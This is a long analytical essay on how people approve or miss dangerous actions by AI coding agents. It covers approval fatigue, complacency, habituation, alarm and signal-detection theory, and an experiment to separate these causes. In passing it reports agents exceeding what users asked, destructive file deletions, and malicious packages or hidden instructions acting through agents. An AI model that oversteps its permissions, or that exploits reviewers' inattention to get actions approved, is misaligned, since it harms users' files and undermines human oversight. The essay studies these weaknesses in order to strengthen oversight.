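Complacency requires a choice about how much to check, an independent standard for how much is enough, and measured failures. Live monitoring is the closest to watching the gauges, because the person decides when to look, often has other work to do, and may see the agent succeed many times. The standard is harder to set. In the flight simulation, a displaced pointer stayed displaced for ten seconds, so it was possible to work out how often a good observer should look. A file deletion may take one second. By the same rough calculation as before, a person who glances at the screen every ten seconds would catch about one such deletion in ten as it happened, and would still have to stop it. A person who misses the deletion isn't complacent if no realistic rate of looking would have been enough. The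 concept fits better when the agent spends several minutes doing the wrong thing, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program.

For an action prompt, the standard would be a list of facts that settle whether the command is acceptable, and the approver has to be able to get those facts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that effective approval means judging each decision as an expert in the task would. The approver has to anticipate unintended outcomes, follow the agent's plan and remember its earlier actions, and current interfaces aren't designed to help with this. An approver who can't get the necessary facts fails for a different reason from one who can but doesn't look at them.

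Mitchell and colleagues also point out that users pursue their own goals while overseeing the agent, so competing work is common. In the flight simulation, the target drifted whenever a person looked away to check the gauges, but a prompt waits, so the person can put other work aside and examine the command, though this takes some time. When watching the gauges was people's only task, they detected the failures very well. If the attentional account also holds for prompts, people with nothing to do except answer them should catch bad commands well too. If they still let bad commands through, something other than competing work must explain it.

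Plan approval also lets the person decide how much to examine, with no time limit. Learned trust is a weaker explanation for how people review plans, though, because one plan may replace dozens of prompts, so people see fewer plans, and they learn whether a plan was good only after the agent has carried it out. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than action prompts. This doesn't suggest that they have stopped reading plans, although some rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different. Setting a standard for checking a plan is also hard, because the reviewer has to imagine step by step how the plan would unfold to decide which facts matter.

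Approving an agent's plan can make people review its later work less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who studies a plan carefully but then ignores the agent's departures from it may be complacent in monitoring the agent, but not in approving the plan.

Result review meets the conditions at least as well as live monitoring. Reviewers can choose how much to check, or not to review at all, and the next job competes for their time. A standard for checking is also easier to set. As in the life-support experiments, someone can list the evidence to open before accepting the work: the tests to run, the files to compare and the totals to recalculate. An experimenter can then count both the checks that people omit and the faulty results they accept. The standard would also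 need a deadline, because even a thorough check of the archive would be a day late if the administrator did it on Monday.

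## How often do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 people each got an action prompt for a dangerous command, and 910 of them approved it. They were paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was measuring their answers to the prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

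The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the commands they reviewed, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

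Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, presumably because the missed commands were less obviously dangerous.

### What the 13.6% leaves out

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the 13.6% score alone doesn't show whether they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of action prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so some of them could tell the difference. But this compares different people doing different work. Anthropic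 did measure how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. In March, it found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, so the classifier doesn't score well just by blocking everything.

The test environment matters too, because a command that wipes a home directory is a disaster on someone's own laptop but may be only a nuisance on a machine set up for a study. Some testers may have understood the command and reasonably not cared. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The experiment can't separate these effects because, as far as Anthropic reports, the vendor recorded only the answer, not how the tester reached it. A tester could miss the danger by not reading the command, not understanding it, or assuming the test environment made it safe. Only the first is clearly a failure to check, which complacency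 requires.

Anthropic hasn't published the commands or said how many different ones there were. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials are much weaker evidence for the classifier's 89% than trials of 1,053 different commands would be.

Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. No fuller paper or direct replication seems to have appeared since. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he readily believed people who constantly have to approve actions don't do it safely. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed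 considerably more than Anthropic had reported in March.

In March, Anthropic reported a lower figure than 89%. The classifier had caught 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic had collected some of those 52 because an employee refused them, so people working on their own projects sometimes catch such actions. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve every action by hand. The August experiment compares the classifier with paid testers, so it doesn't show how well a careful owner of the files would have done.

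### Early and late in a session

Testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This suggests that people pay less attention as they answer more prompts, but it doesn't show any individual tester getting worse, because each saw only one dangerous command.

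The people who saw the dangerous command early may have differed from those who saw it late. Suppose that slow readers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and fast clickers refuse 5%, however many prompts they have already seen. If slow readers make up four-fifths of the early group, that group refuses 17%. If only fast clickers get through the 50 prompts that come before the dangerous one, the late group refuses 5%. This example produces the reported figures without any change in anyone's attention.

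Placing the dangerous prompt at random would remove much of this problem, although testers whose sessions ended before the chosen position would still drop out of the late group. Anthropic says only that the change came "partway through" each session, so the position could have been random, fixed or tied to the clock. If it came after a set number of minutes, fast clickers would meet it after more prompts than slow readers. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the late group. With 100 people in it, 5% would be 5 refusals, and a few more or fewer would change that rate noticeably.

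Even if the decline is real, it accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, which would have prevented about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Repetition could still have a larger effect, because even the early testers had already answered some prompts and may have brought habits from earlier work. But most of them missed the danger well before they had answered 50 prompts in that session.

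### Experiments with more bad requests

Two smaller experiments do report how people treated harmless requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting data. The agent made 18 requests. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as requests to read recent bank transactions, permanently delete an old timesheet or buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

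The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the 7 excessive requests and let 94.1% of the necessary ones through. They took an average of 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, so a quick answer isn't always careless. Refusals varied widely by request. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the phone call, though many people would probably welcome it. The excessive actions in this experiment therefore weren't necessarily dangerous, and people who approved one hadn't necessarily overlooked a problem.

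In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who used a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. The table compares these two groups with Anthropic's testers.

| Experiment | People | Unsafe or excessive requests | Refused of these | Refused of the others |
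|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the rarity of bad requests explains their different results. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers got commands in the middle of coding work. Rarity may matter, because someone who meets a bad request every other time soon learns to look for them, and Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers who seldom meet violations may behave differently from their volunteers. An experiment on rarity would have to keep the people, requests and prompts the same and change only the share of bad requests.

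In Yan's experiment, a model allowed 8 of the necessary actions by itself for a second group of 44 people, which left them 10 prompts, 7 of them excessive. They approved 46.1% of the excessive requests, against 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. Seeing fewer prompts, with a higher share of them excessive, did not make people stricter. But excessive requests were far more common in both groups than anyone would expect in ordinary use, so the result is weak evidence of how people review when only one request in a hundred is excessive.

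A third group first chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never act for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. When the agent then asked about the same excessive actions, this group approved 66.8% of the requests. This group is harder to compare with the other two, because its members got prompts only where they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. Still, people clearly don't catch bad actions at a single rate.

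### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of action prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. But Anthropic also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which makes the inference much weaker.

Two users can approve the same share of prompts but catch very different numbers of dangerous commands. Suppose each sees 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands. A careful user refuses 9 of the dangerous commands, along with 21 harmless ones that they wanted done differently. A careless user refuses 1 dangerous command and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts.

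The same point can be written as a formula. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous commands the user refuses, and *h* the share of harmless commands the user refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

If *d* is 1%, users who catch every dangerous command have an approval rate only one percentage point lower than users who catch none. A small change in how often users refuse harmless commands would hide that difference. But if more than 3% of prompts are dangerous, users who refuse only 3% of prompts must be approving some dangerous commands. Nobody has published the share of Claude Code prompts that are dangerous. OpenAI's reviewing agent denied about 1% of the requests that reached it, so the 1% assumed here is at least plausible.

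The approval rate also depends on which actions produce a prompt. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt, so the rate excludes the most obviously harmless actions. Users can also approve all future actions of a given type, which removes more routine commands from the total. The actions that still produce a prompt should be somewhat riskier than the agent's actions overall, and users still approve nearly all of them.

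In March, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. Refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3%, but this doesn't show that users became less careful, since newer models may have proposed better commands and the two figures may cover different users. Users reject plans far more often than actions, which is better evidence that something about action prompts leads users to approve quickly, although plans and actions are different kinds of request.

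In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services. Developers apparently pay more attention where they see more risk.

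Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code is result review, so care in one kind of review doesn't reliably carry over to another. Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. All of this is self-reported, and developers may have understood "close review" differently.

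### When no prompt appears

Many users have arranged to skip approval prompts, for example with an allow rule, a setting that lets matching commands run without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files just as `rm` can. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

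Another way is bypass mode, which skips the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, and 62% of users have either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of them may be following Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode in isolated environments where the agent can't do damage. Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from the ones on people's own machines.

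UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Without requiring approval, 14.5% of them allowed any Python program and 22.2% allowed any `rm` command. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. If the administrator with the full file server allowed all `rm` commands, the agent could delete the exports without a prompt. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the ones who published theirs may not be typical.

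Users can end up with a broad rule without deliberately choosing one. After a user has allowed similar actions several times, Claude Code offers to add a rule, and UpGuard found that the offered rule can cover a command with any arguments. A user who has approved a few particular downloads can therefore end up allowing all downloads. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may simply have been tired of answering.

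These settings change what it means to miss a dangerous action. Someone who has turned the prompts off decided earlier to let a whole class of commands run without approval. If they were careless, it was in making that decision, not in judging whether a particular folder should be deleted. The settings also affect the approval rate, since people who find prompts tiresome are likely to turn them off and no longer be counted.

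### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two failures when they analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly come from GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

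Faults in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, so six reports must involve both problems. Zhong and colleagues also found that faults in the model contributed to 168 reports and faults in the surrounding program's safeguards to 218, so user review was seldom the only fault.

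We can't tell from the counts how often people catch dangerous actions, because someone who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. The larger count for automatic approval doesn't show that it is more dangerous than answering prompts, because we don't know how many people work each way. The reports do show that both failures happen outside experiments, and that more careful reading would help with only some of them.

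One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, a common way to install a Python package. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, and the build reads the user's private login key. A user who studies either prompt for a minute still learns only which command will run. To find out what it will do, they would have to read the script and the code it calls.

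## Is approval fatigue complacency, habituation or something else?

"Approval fatigue" usually refers to the decline in attention to action prompts that people attribute to answering many of them. Zhong and colleagues link it to decision fatigue, the idea in psychology that making many decisions wears people out. Other things also build up over a session besides the tiredness the name suggests.

By the fiftieth prompt, a user has watched the agent succeed many times and has seen the same dialog box fifty times. Nearly every interruption was unnecessary, few or none of the commands were dangerous, and an hour or more may have passed. Any of these could make the user less careful. Because they occur together, a falling refusal rate doesn't show which one is responsible.

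Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If users have become complacent because the agent keeps succeeding, they should become more careful after seeing it fail. If they have habituated to a familiar approval box and no longer take it in, a box that looks different should get more attention. The cry-wolf effect, a weaker response to alarms that have mostly been false, should shrink when the alarms are more often right. The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that seldom occur, should shrink when dangers are more frequent. Tiredness should depend on how long people have worked, regardless of how the prompts look, and should lift with rest.

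"Complacency" here means neglecting a system because it has earned one's trust. If the word were defined only by behaviour, as checking too little and so missing errors, it could fit all five cases. A user who stops reading prompts out of habit would then be complacent, even though the cause is habituation.

### A familiar box

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a licence agreement, the more users accepted it blindly. Polite requests and button texts that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. The study used response times and visits to the help page to tell considered answers from hasty ones.

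They suggest that years of licence agreements had habituated users to such dialogs. That is plausible, but they inferred it, because the experiment varied the dialog and not the users' history. Such inferences are common in this field. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) review eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings, seven of which inferred it from behaviour such as ignoring a warning. Critics of complacency research objected to the same kind of reasoning.

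Vance and colleagues measured habituation more directly. Fifteen people spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days, rating the severity of warnings. Each of 40 warnings appeared four times a day. Half always looked the same, and the others varied, with a symbol, a red background or an animation. The researchers also showed new pictures of ordinary software every day to separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness. Responses in visual areas of the brain weakened with repetition, and the average number of times people's eyes came to rest on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The decline was smaller for warnings that varied, and attention partly recovered overnight.

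Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment, because a weaker brain response doesn't have to mean a worse decision. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from what they believed was an independent app store, and saw about five permission warnings a day. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging their credit card, and had tested them on the list. With warnings that always looked the same, the students rejected 87% of these apps at the start and 55% at the end. With warnings that changed in appearance, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

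These students knew which permissions to refuse, and the screen listed them in plain words, so missing information can't explain the decline. Rarity can't explain much of it either, since about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. But boredom or learned trust could, because the students had time to get bored and those who installed a forbidden app saw no harm come of it. Both should have affected the two groups about equally, so the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence that appearance matters. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the decline, because a flashing red box might also make a tired person more alert.

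Habituation can also spread from one dialog to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people online sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, people had to dismiss a routine notification. Each person also saw one security message, placed at random either after the first picture (before any notification) or after the fifteenth. One of these messages, a website's request for the user's location, looked much like the notification. About 25% of people allowed it after the first picture and about 46% after the fifteenth, based on the reported odds. For a slightly less similar request to install a browser add-on, the share rose from about 25% to 39%. Two messages that looked quite different from the notification showed no such increase.

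Vance and colleagues tested for fatigue by showing some people a picture of a yellow duck in place of the security message. People dismissed the duck no faster the fifteenth time than the first, so the researchers concluded that fatigue was not the cause. But the whole task took about five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about somebody who has been coding for two hours. The researchers also concede that people may have become more absorbed in the pictures or learned where to click.

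Action prompts are well suited to producing this effect because a prompt to edit a file and a prompt to delete a folder use the same box and the same keys, and differ only in a line of text. The 2018 review describes an earlier experiment in which users saw a rapid series of identical dialogs and then one with different contents. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. Anthropic's testers refused a similar share of dangerous commands (13.6%), but the tasks were different and the match is probably a coincidence.

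### Is an action prompt an alarm?

People who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011) treats this as an economic problem, with attention as the scarce resource. Each false alarm or unnecessary question leaves users with less attention for other warnings, but the designer of a needless dialog doesn't bear that loss.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when it is silent. Someone who stays at their desk during a fire alarm complies too little. The people in the flight simulation who saw a green "OK" light and neglected the gauges relied too much. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance.

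In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Students did a tracking task and a monitoring task with an imperfect automated aid. An aid that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, but one that gave false alarms reduced both. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did.

The cry-wolf effect and complacency therefore involve opposite attitudes to the automation. A person affected by cry-wolf has stopped believing its alarms, while a complacent person assumes that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. Neither checks, so a missed fault looks the same in both cases. The word "comply" is also confusing when applied to agents, because complying with an alarm would mean investigating or refusing the command, but in ordinary speech a user who approves the command complies with the agent.

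An action prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode is more like a form that needs a signature than an alarm, because it doesn't mean that anything has detected a danger. If 1% of prompts concern dangerous commands, then 99 out of 100 would be false alarms, which would be an extremely bad rate for an alarm. But a user who understands what a prompt means has no reason to treat the harmless ones as mistakes.

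Users may also rely on the absence of a warning. If the prompt for `rm -r exports/2023` looks just like the prompt for creating an empty file, someone may assume that a really dangerous command would come with a special warning. This is closer to complacency than to the cry-wolf effect, even though the prompt has interrupted the user.

When an automated reviewer clears routine actions and refers only doubtful ones to a person, each prompt is an alarm that something looked wrong. The user's response should then depend on how often earlier referrals were justified. This makes the cry-wolf effect a more likely explanation for approval fatigue here than under a setting that prompts for every edit.

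Many people do heed warnings of danger. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded over 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary use. Users continued through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued through a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, which secures connections to websites. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* puts the figure for Chrome's SSL warnings at 70%.

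These users had presumably dismissed many other dialogs, yet most of them stopped at a warning about malicious software. So habitually clicking "OK" doesn't make people ignore every warning. The gap between the browsers' SSL warnings also suggests that design, or differences between the browsers' users, can matter more than a general level of warning fatigue. The comparison with agents is limited because leaving a suspicious website is usually a small inconvenience, while refusing a command holds up the user's own work. It is also limited because a person who continues to a site they know well may be right to do so, just as a quick approval may be right.

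### Dangers that seldom occur

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to decide that no tool was there when tools were rare.

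This experiment had no automation to trust, so misses that look like complacency can come from rarity alone. An experiment on agents has to separate complacency from the effect of rarity, which is difficult because an agent that seldom proposes anything dangerous is also fairly reliable.

People can miss far more when targets are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. Thirty of the 78 illegal items each appeared in less than 0.15% of cases, and players spotted these 27% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports. When items appeared in more than 1% of cases, players spotted them 92% of the time. Similarly, a user who is alert to `rm` might still miss a type of damage that agents almost never cause.

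Reading a command differs from searching a crowded picture because the command is right in front of the user, but part of the explanation could still apply. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. They seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and to stop searching earlier. A user may likewise read only the first few words of a command before deciding that it is fine.

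Some misses in laboratory searches are also slips of the hand, where people press the wrong key and realise just afterwards that they saw the target. They catch many of these mistakes when they can correct their last answer, but a user who approves a deletion usually can't take it back.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People broaden a category when clear examples of it become rare, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Someone who rarely sees a dangerous command might therefore start refusing mildly unusual ones. Cox compares the two effects and examines the role of feedback, which matters here because users often never learn whether an approval was a mistake.

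### Worse judgement or a higher threshold

A user who refuses fewer dangerous commands than before may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or more willing to approve commands in general. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every command gives the user some impression of danger, and that the user refuses when this impression passes a threshold. Dangerous commands make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from dangerous and harmless commands overlap, so the user will make mistakes wherever the threshold lies.

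Suppose a user judges 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless commands while fresh, and the same number of each late in the day. The table shows two possible results for the later session.

| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Discrimination (*d′*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 691 | 67 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Later, readier to approve | 309 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Later, worse at telling them apart | 309 | 67 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

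The user misses the same number of dangerous commands in both later cases. Only the refusals of harmless commands reveal the difference. With *H* for the share of dangerous commands refused and *F* for the share of harmless ones refused, the calculation is:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

threshold = −z(*F*)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(69.1%) is 0.5 and z(6.7%) is −1.5. For the fresh user, *d′* is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. A user who refuses dangerous and harmless commands equally often has a *d′* of 0, however many they refuse.

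Hossain and colleagues also reported both shares, so *d′* can be calculated for their experiment, though only roughly, because the figures pool different people and requests. With the conventional prompt, *d′* is about 1.3. Another 20 volunteers saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. They refused 67.5% of the unsafe requests and 12.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.6. They were better at telling the requests apart, and their threshold for refusing was somewhat lower. They also took longer, with a median of 38.6 seconds per decision compared with 16.3 for the conventional prompt.

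Half of the requests were unsafe and a session lasted only about 20 minutes, so neither the rarity of unsafe requests nor long repetition is a good explanation for the volunteers' mistakes with the conventional prompt. They probably made mistakes largely because the prompt left out information they needed, which is a sixth explanation, unrelated to fatigue.

There is no figure for the share of harmless commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If it was 3% early on, as in ordinary use, their *d′* was about 0.9 when they were refusing 17% of dangerous commands. Refusals of dangerous commands later fell to 5%. If the testers had become readier to approve but no worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, their refusals of harmless commands must have fallen to about 0.5%. If those refusals stayed at 3%, *d′* fell to about 0.2, which means the testers could by then hardly tell the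 two kinds of command apart.

That figure would help to choose between the explanations. The low-prevalence and cry-wolf effects should mainly raise the threshold. Habituation, tiredness and complacency should mainly reduce discrimination, because the user takes in less of the evidence. The division isn't clean, because someone who stops reading still has to respond and will usually press "approve", which also raises the threshold.

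### Low at the start, lower later

Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Tiredness can't explain this unless they were already tired when they started. Complacency that builds up during a session doesn't explain it either, because in the flight simulation the effect appeared only after people had some experience with the automation.

The testers may have already had these habits when they started. They were professionals who had probably answered many dialogs, perhaps including those of other agents, and the Batman experiment shows that habituation can carry over to a message that people haven't seen before in the session. Their earlier work could also have led them to trust agents and to expect danger to be rare. But earlier experience could be used to explain any starting level, so it explains little unless somebody measures that experience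 or tests people who have none.

The students with the app store had used phones for years and must have seen many permission requests, but they began by rejecting 87% of the forbidden apps. They had a short list of things to refuse, and the warnings used the words on the list. The testers had to recognise a dangerous command by themselves, on a machine whose contents they may not have cared about. These differences seem more likely than repetition to explain the testers' starting level of 17%.

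The five explanations fit the later decline better, if it is real, because all five predict it. Habituation has the most direct support from studies of dialogs, because the Batman experiment placed its message at random and found an effect after only 14 notifications. There is also a strong case for complacency, since the attentional account requires other work competing for people's attention, and the testers had coding to do. The published figures aren't enough to choose between them.

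### An experiment to separate them

A suitable experiment would give everyone the same coding job and the same dangerous final command, but vary one part of their experience before that command. Random assignment would spread slow readers and fast clickers roughly evenly across the groups. Everyone would answer 60 prompts before the final command, except in the test of tiredness.

| Explanation | Group that should refuse more often | Comparison group |
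|---|---|---|
| Complacency from experienced reliability | Has seen the agent make six obvious but harmless errors | Has seen no errors |
| Habituation | Gets the final command in a dialog with a new layout | Gets it in the usual dialog |
| Cry-wolf effect | Has seen six red warnings, all on dangerous commands | Has seen as many dangerous commands and red warnings, but on different prompts |
| Low-prevalence effect | Has seen the agent make six dangerous errors | Has seen six obvious but harmless errors |
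| Tiredness | Gets the command as the first prompt, before doing any work | Gets it as the first prompt, after two hours of coding without prompts |

In the cry-wolf comparison, the final command would carry a red warning for both groups. The comparison between harmless and dangerous errors is the most informative about complacency, because both groups would have equal reason to distrust the agent but only one would have learned to expect danger. If six harmless errors were enough to make people careful, the better explanation would be how reliable they had found the agent. If only the dangerous errors made people careful, it would be how rarely they had encountered danger.

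The experimenters would also have to record when people refused harmless commands, and which files or details they opened before answering. At the end, they could show each person the final command again and ask what it would do. If someone approved the command earlier but can now explain the danger, they failed to check or didn't care. Those who still can't explain it lacked the knowledge, and changing the number or appearance of prompts wouldn't have given it to them.

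The sample would have to be large, because each person gives only one answer to the final command. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as 17% against 5% requires about 105 people in each group. A difference of 17% against 11% requires about 525 in each group, so a single comparison would need as many people as Anthropic's whole experiment.

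## Do people who approve single actions lose track of the whole task?

A person who approves a bad command may have seen the agent's earlier steps and lost track of the task, or may never have received the facts that mattered. The approval looks the same in both cases. Paying more attention would help in the first case, but the second requires a prompt that includes the missing facts.

### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

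Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most researchers use, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is anticipating their state in the near future.

At level 1, the administrator with the full file server notices that the agent has copied the customer exports to the archive folder. At level 2, they understand that the archive will hold the only copy once the originals are gone. At level 3, they foresee that this copy will disappear on Sunday. An administrator who watches every step can reach level 1 without reaching level 3, because level 3 here requires knowing about a scheduled job that no step mentions.

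The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of situation awareness and of readiness to step in when automation does the work. According to a presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, people in this position find it hard to detect that the system has failed and to work out what state it is in. One of the presentation's examples is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The same digits meant a gentle descent in one autopilot mode and a steep one in the other. A shell command can also be harmless or destructive depending on something outside the command. But pilots can check the active mode on a display, while a user who is shown only the command may have no way to check what it depends on.

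Complacency is only one possible cause of low awareness. Endsley and her co-author Esin Kiris also list a shift from active to passive processing and changes in the feedback people receive. So an operator who is not complacent and checks the displays as often as the job requires could still understand less than someone doing the work by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the out-of-the-loop problem to AI agents. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators lose skills and awareness as a system becomes more capable, which leaves them least prepared at the most critical moments. They think the same is starting to happen to users of agents, and cite developers who feel distant from the code they have to review. Much of their evidence comes from such self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it doesn't show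 that answering prompts to approve actions reduces awareness.

### An expert system that needs consent

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or choose a course of action. The level of automation ranged from none to full. At one level in between, the system acted only with the operator's consent, much as an agent does when it uses action prompts. Later the expert system failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured people's situation awareness and how long they took to decide after the failure.

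People with low awareness took longer to decide. Awareness and performance after the failure tended to get worse as automation increased, but the middle levels, which included consent, preserved them better than full automation did. Keeping people involved in the decision therefore seems to help.

The participants had no second task, so their awareness can't have fallen because of competing work, which mattered so much in the flight simulation. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out what the situation calls for, but they can consent to a suggested route as long as they find nothing wrong with it.

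The experiment measured how quickly people could take over, not whether they refused bad proposals. Users of an agent rarely have to take over within seconds, but they need a similar understanding to refuse a command, because they then have to tell the agent what to do instead.

### Does more automation mean less awareness?

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains that research on levels of automation has mainly aimed to reduce out-of-the-loop problems. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

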